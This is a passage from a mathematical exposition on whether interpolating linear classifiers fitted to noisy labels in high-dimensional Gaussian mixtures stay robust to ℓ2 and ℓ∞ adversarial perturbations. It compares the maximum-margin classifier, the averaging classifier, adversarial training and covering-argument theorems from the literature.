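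Changing the number of examples or the dimension cannot remove this limit. With ‖μ‖ = 40 and d = 1,000,000, raising n from 100 to about 1,040 increases a from 11.6 to its maximum of 20, and at n = 2,000 a falls to 19. A perturbation of 23 therefore defeats the interpolating classifier for any number of examples in the range where the formulas apply, although the direction μ still has a safety distance of 17.

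The bound on the cosine also implies that whenever overfitting is benign on clean data, there are perturbation sizes for which a robust classifier exists and ŵ fits all the training labels robustly but fails on almost every attacked test point. These sizes exist because m and ‖μ‖ are both above a, and the gap between a and ‖μ‖ is at least half of ‖μ‖ when η = 0.1. The bound also limits how much strength an attacker loses by using only consistent attacks. If the cosine is at most 0.5, these attacks are at least √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 87% as strong as unrestricted ones.

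### What the published theorems guarantee

The theorem of Chen and colleagues certifies a much smaller range of ε. As written, its proof does not cover a noise rate of 10% or perturbations above 1/2, so it does not apply to the example at ε = 5. Even without these restrictions and with all constants set to 1, its robust bound is meaningful only for a small part of the range in which ŵ succeeds. The table compares the centre distance from the direct calculation with the largest ε for which the bracket in the bound is positive.

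| ‖μ‖ | Largest ε with a positive bracket | a |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 48.5 |

The second row has the strongest signal the theorem allows in this setting, because the theorem requires d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² with C at least 1. For ‖μ‖ = 40, most of the discrepancy comes from the triangle inequality in the proof. With constants set to 1, the theorem's lower bound on a at ε = 0 is ‖μ‖²/√d = 1.6. Restoring the missing factor √n = 10 raises it to 16, and multiplying by 1 − 2η = 0.8 to account for the wrong labels lowers it to 12.8, close to the 11.6 from the full formula.

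The robust guarantee that follows from Chatterji and Long's analysis of ŵ becomes stronger when a sharper lower bound on a replaces theirs. The bound of Wang and Thrampoulidis supplies the factor √n for Gaussian noise and weak signals. The estimate of Hashimoto and colleagues covers strong signals as well and holds for sub-Gaussian noise. Under their conditions, and for ε below both a and m,

robust error ≤ η + (1 − η)exp(−c(a − ε)²),

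with a ≥ c′(1 − 2η)/√(ηn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

Chen and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the error, which cannot show that robustness fails. The two-sided estimate of a is enough to show this when the signal is weak and the noise is Gaussian, because a is then at most a constant times ρ√(d/n), while m is at least a constant times √(d/n). A small enough ρ separates them whatever the constants are. For strong signals, a and m are both of order √(d/n), so an estimate up to constant factors cannot separate them. The gap between 133 and 167 in that case depends on the direct calculation, which is exact for orthogonal noise and an approximation otherwise.

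With n fixed and ‖μ‖ = d^r, the published theorem covers a constant ε and r up to 1/2. The formula for a allows ε to grow as a power of the dimension d, and r to exceed 1/2. The entries below give the order of the largest ε for each property, with n and η fixed.

| r | Robust error of ŵ near η | Robust error of the direction μ near η | ŵ fits all labels robustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no ε, not even 0 | d^0.2 | d^0.5 |
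| 0.3 | d^0.1 | d^0.3 | d^0.5 |
| 0.4 | d^0.3 | d^0.4 | d^0.5 |
| 0.5 | d^0.5 | d^0.5 | d^0.5 |
| 0.7 | d^0.5 | d^0.7 | d^0.5 |

For r between 1/4 and 1/2, the largest perturbation ŵ can withstand becomes a vanishing fraction of the largest that the direction μ can withstand as d grows. At r = 0.3, for example, the fraction shrinks like d^(−0.2). At r = 1/2 the two sizes differ only by a constant factor. For larger r their orders differ again, because the wrong labels keep a at order √d while the distance between the clusters continues to grow.

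## Would a classifier that does not fit the noise be more robust?

The interpolating classifier ŵ fails at many perturbation sizes that the direction μ withstands. The wrong labels, which ŵ has to fit, may explain part of this gap, and the small sample may explain the rest. A classifier that does not have to fit any label helps to separate the two costs. The simplest one uses the average of the signed examples as its weight vector:

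x̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analysed this averaging classifier on Gaussian clusters with correct labels. If the signal is strong enough, the classifier achieves a low clean error with a single training example.

### The centre distance of the average

Suppose the noise is standard Gaussian and a share η of the training labels is wrong. The signed examples then average to (1 − 2η)μ plus noise with variance 1/n in each coordinate. This noise has length about √(d/n) and is nearly perpendicular to μ, so by direct calculation

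**centre distance of x̄ = (1 − 2η)‖μ‖²/√((1 − 2η)²‖μ‖² + d/n) = (1 − 2η)ρ√(d/n)/√(1 + (1 − 2η)²ρ).**

Dividing by the centre distance a of ŵ and squaring gives

(centre distance of x̄ / a)² = 1 + 4η(1 − η)ρ(2 + ρ)/(1 + (1 − 2η)²ρ).

With correct labels (η = 0), the ratio is 1 at every signal strength. Every example needs the same correction from its own noise vector, so ŵ weights all examples equally and points along x̄. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore does not reduce robustness when the labels are correct and d is large enough for the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal. When some labels are wrong, the ratio exceeds 1, but only slightly if ρ is small.

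The table uses n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, and ten labels are wrong in every column except the third. The last column gives the distance of the mislabelled training points from the boundary of x̄. A negative distance means x̄ does not fit their wrong labels.

| ‖μ‖ | Centre distance of the direction μ | x̄, all labels correct | x̄, ten wrong labels | ŵ, ten wrong labels | Mislabelled points under x̄ |
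|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 83 |
| 100 | 100 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 48.5 | 16 |
| 200 | 200 | 179 | 170 | 92 | −117 |
| 400 | 400 | 388 | 382 | 119 | −352 |

In the first two rows, the averaging classifier also fits the wrong labels, although its formula doesn't require it to. Each example adds its own noise vector to x̄, and this contribution outweighs the signal whenever ρ is below 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 here. Averaging therefore doesn't leave the noise unfitted when the signal is weak, so the comparison with correct labels is more informative.

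### With a weak signal, the data are too few

For ‖μ‖ = 40, correcting all ten wrong labels raises the centre distance of ŵ only from 11.6 to 14.9, so the classifier still fails under a perturbation of 20. Memorised label errors therefore cannot be the main reason it fails at ε = 20.

No other method of learning a linear classifier would succeed either, unless something is known about μ in advance. With correct labels and Gaussian noise, the likelihood of any candidate for μ depends on the data only through x̄. If all directions of μ are equally likely beforehand, then even once x̄ is known, the part of μ perpendicular to x̄ is equally likely to point in any perpendicular direction. Turning the weight vector away from x̄ therefore loses some centre distance for certain, while guessing a perpendicular direction typically adds or subtracts only about 0.04. So no method can reliably reach a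 centre distance above 14.9. Wrong labels cannot raise this limit, because a learner with correct labels could flip some of them at random.

Most of the gap between 11.6 and 40 in the comparison with μ is therefore statistical, in the terms of Vilucchio and colleagues. A better training method can raise 11.6 to at most 14.9.

Knowledge about μ can change the result greatly. If μ has a single nonzero coordinate of size 40, that coordinate of x̄ is about 32 with ten wrong labels, while the largest of the other 999,999 is about 0.5. A learner who knows that μ is sparse can keep only the large coordinate and obtain a centre distance of 40. Neither x̄ nor ŵ exploits sparsity, because rotating the data rotates both of them in the same way.

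### With a strong signal, the wrong labels are to blame

For ‖μ‖ = 400, by contrast, fitting the wrong labels reduces the attainable centre distance more than the small sample does. The small sample reduces it only from 400 to 388, and averaging over ten wrong labels reduces it to 382. Requiring the classifier to fit those labels with the largest possible margin reduces it to 119.

At ε = 130, ŵ fits all 100 labels robustly because its training margin is about 159, but its robust test error is near 1. The averaging classifier does not fit the ten wrong labels, and its robust test error is 0.100, the noise level.

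More data also lets averaging withstand perturbations that ŵ cannot withstand at any sample size. With ‖μ‖ = 40 and 10% wrong labels in a million dimensions, the centre distance of ŵ never exceeds 20, but that of x̄ keeps growing with n. It reaches 26 at about 710 examples, which is enough to withstand a perturbation of 23, and 33 at 2,000 examples.

### Between the average and the maximum margin

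Averaging and interpolation are the two ends of a continuous range of classifiers. Let q be the share of the total weight that a weighted average v of the signed examples gives to the mislabelled ones, with equal weights within each group. The calculation behind m and a then gives

‖v‖² = (1 − 2q)²‖μ‖² + (d/n)[(1 − q)²/(1 − η) + q²/η],

centre distance of v = (1 − 2q)‖μ‖²/‖v‖.

Setting q = η gives x̄. The q that makes v shortest gives ŵ, and the length of v is then m.

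Adversarial training with ε above m gives classifiers in this range. Its finite minimiser points in the direction of a weighted average whose length is exactly ε, so each ε between m and ‖x̄‖ determines a value of q. The table shows how the minimiser changes with ε when ‖μ‖ = 400, m is 158.6 and ‖x̄‖ is 335.3.

| Training ε | Weight on mislabelled examples | Centre distance | Mislabelled points, distance from the boundary |
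|---|---|---|---|
| any below m | 44% | 119 | 159 |
| 160 | 42% | 167 | 93 |
| 165 | 39% | 217 | 19 |
| 200 | 30% | 320 | −170 |
| 250 | 22% | 361 | −274 |
| 300 | 15% | 377 | −328 |

A classifier trained against perturbations of size 150 fails against them, but one trained against size 165 easily withstands perturbations of that size. The change is abrupt because v is shortest at ŵ, and near a minimum a small increase in length allows a large change in q. Lengthening v by less than 1% is enough to raise the centre distance from 119 to 167.

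The classifier trained at 165 still fits every wrong label on unperturbed data. In this example, demanding the largest possible margin on the mislabelled points harms robustness more than fitting them does. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) makes a related point about earlier regression results, which show that particular interpolating estimators fail but do not rule out robust ones.

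A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the training loss, gives the same directions as adversarial training with ε above m. With the exponential loss, both methods select the weight vector with the lowest clean loss among those of some fixed length. The gain from the penalty therefore depends on the signal in the same way. A strong penalty can raise the centre distance from 119 to almost 382 when ‖μ‖ = 400, but when ‖μ‖ = 40 the distance ranges only from 11.6 to 12.2.

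Stopping early has a similar effect when ε is below m. Gradient descent started at zero takes its first step along x̄, and with small steps the classifier's direction then moves through the same range towards ŵ. At ε = 130, the mislabelled points start 352 units from the decision boundary, on the side of their true label, and then cross over. When they are 130 units past the boundary, the classifier fits all the training labels robustly. Its centre distance is still 141, so its robust test error is close to η and robust benign overfitting occurs at this point. As training continues, the margin grows from 130 to 159, the centre distance falls to 119 and the robust test error rises to nearly 1.

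The two distances are equal at 136, so no classifier in this range can both fit all the labels robustly and generalise robustly when ε is larger than that. A classifier in this range can still fit the wrong labels on unperturbed data up to a centre distance of about 228, as the one trained at 165 does. To withstand perturbations of 300, a classifier has to be trained not to fit those labels, even on unperturbed data.

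### The best robust classifier and the price of learning it

The direction μ is the right benchmark for ℓ2 attacks and noise of equal strength in all directions. Dan and colleagues state the general rule, simplifying a theorem that Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2019. For Gaussian clusters with balanced classes, correct labels and noise covariance Σ, the attacker's best strategy is to move the two cluster centres towards each other. Let z be the shift within the budget ε that minimises

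(μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z).

The optimal robust classifier has the weight vector Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the allowed perturbation that minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z). It is also the optimal clean classifier for clusters centred at ±(μ − z). Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r as twice the square root of that minimum, and the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2). For ℓ2 attacks of radius ε and Σ = I, r equals 2(‖μ‖ − ε).

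Kumano gives the optimal direction for ℓ2 attacks explicitly. It is (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves

τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε.

The attack acts like extra noise of variance τ in every direction, which matters most for coordinates with little noise. For example, when μ = (3, 0.3) and the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, the clean optimum puts ten times as much weight on the second coordinate as on the first, because the second is much less noisy. An attack with ε = 1.53 corresponds to τ = 1, and the robust optimum puts about five times as much weight on the first coordinate as on the second. Under this attack, the robust optimum has an error of 7%, while the clean optimum misclassifies almost everything. Dobriban and colleagues show that when the class sizes are unequal, no classifier minimises both clean and robust error, even if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

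How much data does it take to approach the optimum? Dan and colleagues estimate the cluster centre and the covariance from the sample and insert both into the optimal rule. The excess robust error, meaning the amount above the lowest possible, is then at most of order

r · exp(−r²/8) · d/n.

They also prove that no method can do substantially better on every problem with the same r. Their lower bound is of order exp(−(1/8 + o(1))r²) · d/n, where the o(1) term vanishes as r grows. The proof uses the fact that the attacker can always shift the clusters to ±(μ − z), so the robust error is at least the clean error on those closer clusters. Every clean problem with signal-to-noise ratio r arises in this way from some attacked problem, so robust learning at a given r is at least as hard as clean learning at the same r. The upper bound shows that it is hardly any harder, so all of the attacker's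 damage comes from reducing r.

That reduction can still require many more examples under attack. For ℓ2 attacks and Σ = I, the attack multiplies the excess error by roughly exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖ = 5 and ε = 1, the factor is about 90, so reaching the same excess error takes about 90 times as many examples. Dan and colleagues find that the factor stays bounded only while ε is at most of order 1/‖μ‖.

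When the attack is ℓ2 and Σ is known to be I, their method reduces to the averaging classifier. For other attack norms the two differ, and averaging may never reach the optimum. Their simulation used 50 dimensions and an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, with one large coordinate of μ and the other 49 exactly 0.1. The attacker can cancel those 49 coordinates, so the optimal classifier ignores them, but the averaging classifier keeps weight on them no matter how much data is available. When the large coordinate is 1.1, direct calculation gives a robust error of 0.199 for the direction μ and 0.159 for the optimum.

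These rates apply when n is large compared with d. For ‖μ‖ = 40, ε = 20, n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, the formula would give an excess error of about e⁻²⁰⁰ times 10,000, or practically zero, although no learned direction is robust in that setting. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives minimax rates without assuming Gaussian clusters, using a margin condition that limits how much of the data lies near the optimal boundary.

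### When the dimension grows in proportion to the sample

In the regime between the two extremes, n and d grow together at a fixed ratio while ‖μ‖ stays bounded. The noise vectors are not nearly orthogonal, as in benign overfitting theory, and the estimates are not consistent, as in classical statistics, but exact limits can still be derived.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, prove a sharp threshold for correctly labelled Gaussian clusters. Below a critical ratio n/d, some linear classifier fits all the training labels robustly with probability tending to 1. Above it, this probability tends to 0. For ℓ2 attacks the threshold is equivalent to a simple condition. Let c be the cosine of the angle between w and μ, and g a standard normal variable. A robust fit exists if some c satisfies

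**(n/d) · E[max(0, ε − c‖μ‖ + g)²] < 1 − c².**

Without the contribution from its own noise vector, a training example would lie at distance c‖μ‖ − g from the boundary. The expectation measures how far the examples fall short of the required ε. The classifier has to make up this shortfall with its components perpendicular to μ, whose total squared length is 1 − c². The training margin m is the largest ε for which the condition can hold, and the centre distance a is the corresponding value of c‖μ‖.

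When d is much larger than n, the shortfalls are much larger than g, and the condition at the threshold becomes (n/d)(m − a)² = 1 − a²/‖μ‖². The earlier formulas for m and a satisfy this equation at η = 0. The theorem thus confirms them by a different route. Label noise is not part of the theorem, but the same reasoning extends to it by averaging over two groups of examples:

(n/d)[(1 − η)(m − a)² + η(m + a)²] = 1 − a²/‖μ‖².

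The formulas for noisy labels satisfy this as well.

In the proportional regime, fitting the training data is not benign. The table gives the limits, calculated directly, for ‖μ‖ = 3 and ten dimensions per training example. In both cases m is above 3.5, so ŵ fits every label robustly at ε = 1.

| Labels | Classifier | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ŵ | 0.025 | 0.169 |
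| Correct | x̄ | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| Correct | direction μ | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 10% wrong | ŵ | 0.169 | 0.422 |
| 10% wrong | x̄ | 0.128 | 0.287 |
| 10% wrong | direction μ | 0.101 | 0.120 |

More data at the same ratio would not change these numbers. Most of the excess robust error remains when x̄ replaces ŵ, so the shortage of data accounts for more of it than the fit to wrong labels does. But the fit still contributes substantially, since with 10% wrong labels this replacement removes almost half of the excess.

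Below the threshold, the limiting classifier is ŵ regardless of the size of the ℓ2 attack used in training. Above the threshold, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that clean accuracy rises as the training attack gets stronger. Their simulations with 400 dimensions and 100 repetitions match the predicted curves closely.

Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, obtain exact errors for adversarial training with an added ridge penalty, but only conjecture the separability threshold. In their experiments on Gaussian clusters under ℓ2 attacks, a larger training ε always lowered both the clean and the robust test error, with no finite optimum. One possible explanation is that a larger ε moves the classifier from ŵ towards the average x̄, which is the best direction that correctly labelled data can provide when nothing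 is known about μ. They also prove that the robust error approaches its lowest possible value as n/d tends to infinity, for ℓ2 attacks of size at most ‖μ‖. Their formulas could be used to calculate how much tuning the penalty helps, but they fix it at 10⁻⁴ or zero in these experiments.

Both papers report that test error falls steadily as n/d increases, without the peak familiar from linear regression at the threshold where fitting stops being possible. Their experiments on clusters assume correct labels. With wrong labels, test error may not fall steadily, because more data can reduce the centre distance of ŵ.

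Later work extends the exact formulas. Vilucchio and colleagues treat general attack norms and show how ε has to scale with d for the attack to be neither negligible nor overwhelming. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) studies which norm the penalty should use. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) follows the whole course of training, not just its end point, for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time.

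### Interpolation can hurt even without wrong labels

Fitting every training example is harmless for ℓ2 attacks on two clusters with correct labels in very high dimension, but it can reduce robustness under other attacks and data models. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, draw all inputs from a single Gaussian centred at zero and label each by the sign of its first coordinate. They train logistic regression against ℓ∞ attacks, with 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1.

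As they weakened the ridge penalty, robust training accuracy reached 100%. Weakening it further increased the training margin but substantially raised both the clean and the robust test error. Long training without a penalty had the same effect, which early stopping avoided. They call this rise in test error robust overfitting. They also derive the exact errors in the proportional regime, and the numerical solution predicts the benefit of the penalty.

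The attack itself may cause the overfitting. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 moves about 8% of the training points across the true boundary, which in effect gives them wrong labels during training. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with perturbations that leave the first coordinate unchanged, and the overfitting remained.

They conjecture that sparsity explains it. The true rule uses a single coordinate, and an ℓ∞ attacker gains from every additional coordinate with nonzero weight. A strong penalty makes training maximise roughly the average margin, which a sparse weight vector can do well. With a weak penalty, training maximises the smallest margin instead. Some examples lie very close to the true boundary, and pushing each of them away requires weight on many other coordinates. In their simulations, the ratio of the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm of the weights rose and fell with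 the robust error.

In a final experiment, some of the training labels were flipped. Moderate label noise lowered the robust error of the classifier trained without a penalty, because the noisy labels could no longer be fit robustly, which kept training from reaching the maximum-margin solution. A tuned ridge penalty still gave a lower robust error at every noise level tested.

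## Does memorising wrong labels make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Chen and colleagues proved that a linear classifier in the noisy mixture can fit wrong labels and still withstand small perturbations. Other theorems seem to rule this out. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of interpolation, describes adversarial examples as provably unavoidable for classifiers that fit noisy labels. The proofs assume nothing about the kind of classifier, so they also apply to linear ones.

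### The covering argument

A classifier that fits a wrong label misclassifies that training point. If a test point of the same true class lies within ε of the training point, an attacker can cause an error by moving the test point onto it. The ball of radius ε around each memorised wrong label is therefore open to attack, and enough of these balls cover most of the distribution.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) uses this argument for inputs that fill a bounded region of fixed dimension, where every input has some chance of a wrong label. As n grows, every point of the region eventually lies within any chosen distance of a mislabelled example. The clean error can still tend to its minimum, because the patches of wrong predictions around these examples can shrink fast enough to keep their total probability negligible.

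Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, give a version for finite samples. They assume that the true label is a fixed function of the input and that some set of N balls of radius ε/2 has these properties:

- Together the balls hold at least a share s of the distribution.
- Each ball holds at least a share p.
- All points in a ball have the same true label.

Each training label then flips with probability η. If

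n ≥ log(N/δ)/(ηp),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least s, measured against the true labels.

Each training example lands in a given ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least ηp, so the probability that none of the n examples does so is at most (1 − ηp)ⁿ ≤ exp(−ηpn) ≤ δ/N. Summing over the N balls, every ball contains a mislabelled example with probability at least 1 − δ. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so the attacker can move every test point in the balls onto a mislabelled example. If 100 balls of equal weight cover the whole distribution and 10% of labels are wrong, about 9,200 examples are enough for the attacker to make every interpolating classifier fail on every test point, with 99% probability.

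Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, object that nobody knows whether such balls exist for real data, and they prove a theorem that holds for any distribution. Take a closed, bounded region that contains a share s of the distribution's probability, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover it. If n ≥ (8N/(sη)) log(2N/δ), every interpolating classifier has a robust error of at least s/4, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is s/4 because the proof halves s twice. It first counts only the more common true class in the region, then discards the balls with too little probability to reliably receive a mislabelled example, which together hold at most half of that class.

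### The argument needs enormous samples in high dimension

The number of balls usually grows exponentially with the dimension. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2. Filling the unit cube with cubes of side 0.2 takes 5⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is also an unattainable number of images. Yet label noise already harms robustness in experiments with 50,000 images.

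Closing this gap requires further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal draw inputs uniformly from the unit sphere and let the true label depend on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Their classifier returns the observed label at each training point and the true label everywhere else. For ℓ2 attacks of size below 1/4, its robust error tends to zero as the dimension d grows, even with 1.01^d training examples, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost never that close together.

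The same dependence on dimension appears in regression. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* proves that, for inputs spread over the unit cube, every interpolating estimator has extra risk under attack. This extra risk is the expected largest squared label error among the training points within the attacker's reach. For fixed d, the adversarial risk stops converging to zero once ε is of order n^(−1/d), and more training data then increases it. With 10,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.4 in ten and 0.91 in a hundred, where 1 is the full range of a coordinate.

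The damage is easy to produce in low dimension. One simulation in that paper uses 80 training examples, each with a single input between −2 and 2. For an interpolating method that converges at the best possible rate without an attack, the median loss rose from 0.093 to 0.827 when the attacker could shift the input by 0.05. For a smoother that does not interpolate, the loss rose only from 0.072 to 0.158.

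### Mislabelled points in the noisy mixture are too far away

The covering argument yields little for the noisy mixture with standard Gaussian noise, because independent points from the same cluster are typically far apart. The difference between two such points has variance 2 in each of its d coordinates, so the distance between them is about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. In a million dimensions, the distance is about 1,414 ± 1.

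The probability that a fresh test point lies within ε = 20 of a given training example is below 10^(−1,600,000). The theorems use balls of radius 10, which contain even less probability, so covering a fixed share of the distribution would take more than 10^(1,700,000) training examples.

Sanyal and colleagues mention that well-separated Gaussian clusters, cut off at some radius, satisfy their conditions. Two balls are sufficient to meet these conditions, and about 106 examples are then enough at η = 0.1. But each ball must contain a whole cluster, so in a million dimensions its radius is about 1,000 and the theorem concerns attacks of size 2,000.

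Using the actual distance between points lowers this to about 1,414. Beyond that size, one mislabelled example in each cluster is enough to make nearly every test point attackable, whatever kind of classifier fits the labels. If the classifier fits them robustly, the limit is half as large, because the classifier is then wrong throughout a ball of radius ε around each mislabelled example, and an attack can reach that ball from any test point within 2ε of the example. The table compares these limits with the earlier results for 100 examples, ten of them mislabelled.

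| Perturbation size at which | ‖μ‖ = 40 | ‖μ‖ = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| the attacker reaches the boundary of ŵ from a cluster centre | 11.6 | 119 |
| no classifier is robust, even with μ known | 40 | 400 |
| covering defeats every classifier that fits the labels robustly | about 707 | about 707 |
| covering defeats every classifier that fits the labels | about 1,414 | about 1,414 |

In both columns, the covering argument takes effect only after robustness has become impossible for other reasons.

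Below these limits, memorising wrong labels need not reduce robustness. Consider a non-linear classifier that returns the observed label within ε of each training example and follows the averaging classifier x̄ everywhere else. With ‖μ‖ = 400 and ε = 300, it fits all 100 labels robustly, since the training examples are too far apart for their ε-balls to overlap. A mislabelled example could only affect test points within 600 units of it, and they are more than 1,400 away, so the classifier has the same robust error as x̄, 0.100. In contrast, once ε exceeds 136, no linear classifier between x̄ and ŵ can fit these labels robustly and remain robust on test points, because it must fit them with a single flat boundary.

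### The boundary of ŵ lies close to the cluster centres

ŵ therefore fails at ε = 20 and ‖μ‖ = 40 for a different reason. Its boundary is only 11.6 units from each cluster centre, so the attacker can push a typical test point across it without going near any mislabelled example. By direct calculation, the full 20-unit attack brings the test point only about 1.5 units closer to each mislabelled example from its own cluster, leaving it more than 1,400 units away. The attack succeeds because ŵ has a small component along each of the 100 noise vectors, and the attacker moves against all of these components at once.

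Correcting the ten wrong labels would not prevent this failure. When ‖μ‖ = 400, the wrong labels are the main cause of failure, but they still cause it by tilting the boundary.

Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, prove that interpolation can create adversarial examples even without wrong labels. Their inputs are single numbers, and the classifier is a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves with many more frequencies than training examples. In their simplest example, every label is +1. The fitted function is large at the training points, slightly negative right beside them, and barely above zero almost everywhere else. The clean error tends to 0, but an attacker who shifts inputs by an amount of order 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, can make the robust error tend to 1.

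The mixture has a similar imbalance. When ‖μ‖ = 40, ŵ gives every training example a score of 1 on its observed label but gives a cluster centre only 0.11. Narang and colleagues consider the attacker unreasonably strong in linear models on raw inputs, because it can move points in more dimensions than there are training examples. In their own model, the attacker can change only the one-dimensional input.

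### How a classifier extends the wrong labels to new points

Sanyal and colleagues ran an experiment on data that almost exactly matches the noisy mixture. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, added Gaussian noise to make 4,000 training examples, flipped some labels and trained a four-layer network until it fitted every training label. They then attacked the network with an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, about 0.25 per pixel. With a noise variance of 1, the robust error rose sharply over a range of flip rates where the clean error stayed near zero.

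They see this as support for their theorem, but covering cannot be the mechanism. To move a fresh point onto a given mislabelled example from the same cluster, the attacker needs all 784 pixel differences to be below 0.25, which by direct calculation has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷. The adversarial examples were, however, close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last internal layer. So fitting the wrong labels did harm robustness, but through the features the network learned in order to fit them.

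Paleka and Sanyal similarly argue that the damage at realistic sample sizes depends on which interpolating classifier training produces. Their example is data on a line in the plane. If the classifier can change its prediction at a single point, fitting about 1/η examples, roughly one of them mislabelled, leaves a robust error of order ε. If every such change also requires a wide region of wrong predictions just off the line, the robust error is at least a constant. They conjecture that two-layer networks behave like the second kind of classifier, with a sample size polynomial in the dimension and the number of hidden units.

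The effect of wrong labels on robustness also depends on which images are mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit human annotators' labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Roughly 9% of those labels were wrong, but the networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels. Randomly flipping labels at the same rate reduced robustness more. The human errors were concentrated on unusual images, which have few close neighbours for an attacker to exploit.

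### Minimum-norm regression

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* derives its result for linear regression from the length of the fitted weight vector θ̂. An ℓ2 attack of size ε adds at least ε²‖θ̂‖² to the expected squared error. When overfitting is benign, ‖θ̂‖² is at least of order nσ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and T is the total variance of the inputs in the many low-variance directions. This lower bound grows without limit if σ² is much larger than T/n. Without label noise, θ̂ is a projection of the true weight vector, so it is never longer than that vector and the regression stays robust.

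The estimator is the same as in the mixture, since ŵ is the minimum-norm fit to the labels whenever every example is a support vector. The data are different, because in the mixture T is about d and the variance of a ±1 label is at most 1, so σ² cannot exceed T/n when d is larger than n. The length of ŵ in the mixture, roughly √(n/d), shrinks as d grows. The regression theorem also measures squared error instead of misclassification. It involves no adversarial training, but that makes no difference here for ℓ2 attacks with ε below m.

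The paper calls the theorem of Chen and colleagues consistent with its own and attributes the difference to a low noise level. Here, "low" means low relative to T/n. With 100 examples in a million dimensions, T/n is 10,000, so even completely random labels would count as low noise.

### Which claims conflict

The theorems are consistent because their assumptions differ. Chen and colleagues assume that d exceeds n² by a logarithmic factor, while the covering theorems apply to samples that are dense at the scale of the attack. Reaching that density in a Gaussian mixture with small perturbations requires a number of examples exponential in d. The regression theorem requires label noise that is large compared with T/n, which the mixture excludes.

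*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* makes the broader claim that any interpolating procedure "must have abundant adversarial examples" if there is any label noise. This holds when n tends to infinity in a fixed dimension, but not for every n, d and ε. With ‖μ‖ = 40, ŵ is a counterexample at ε = 5. Concluding from the theorem of Chen and colleagues that benign overfitting generally survives an attack would also be wrong, because the same ŵ fails at ε = 15.

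Sanyal and colleagues also argue that adversarial training gains robustness partly by leaving wrong labels unfitted. Their evidence is an experiment on MNIST with 15% random labels. An ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. But about 9,000 of the 60,000 training labels were random, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong ones. In the mixture, adversarial training leaves wrong labels unfitted only when the training ε is above m.

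## What changes when the attacker may alter every coordinate a little?

An ℓ∞ attacker may shift each coordinate of the input by up to ε. This can move a point towards the decision boundary by up to ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖ measures how widely w spreads its weight and ranges from 1 to √d. In a million dimensions, the attacker can therefore move a point towards the boundary by at most ε for some classifiers and by as much as 1,000ε for others.

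With standard Gaussian noise, the earlier formula for the robust error still holds once ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖ replaces ε. The attack reaches the boundary from a cluster centre when ε equals

**μᵀw/‖w‖₁ = a‖w‖/‖w‖₁.**

We call this value the ℓ∞ threshold of w. The robust error is close to η when ε is clearly below the threshold and close to 1 when ε is clearly above it. For a general attack norm, ‖w‖q replaces ‖w‖₁.

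### Fitting the labels spreads ŵ over every coordinate

The maximum-margin classifier ŵ is a weighted sum of the signed examples, so each of its coordinates contains a share of μ plus a normally distributed contribution from the noise vectors. When the signal is weak, the noise makes up most of the length of ŵ. The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation, which gives

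‖ŵ‖₁ ≈ √(2d/π)‖ŵ‖ and an ℓ∞ threshold of about a√(π/(2d)).

For n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ten wrong labels and ‖μ‖ = 40, the centre distance a is 11.6 and the threshold is about 0.014. At ε = 0.01, the robust error is 0.100, the label-noise rate, but at ε = 0.02 it is almost 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1, so shifting every coordinate by 2% of that is enough to defeat the classifier.

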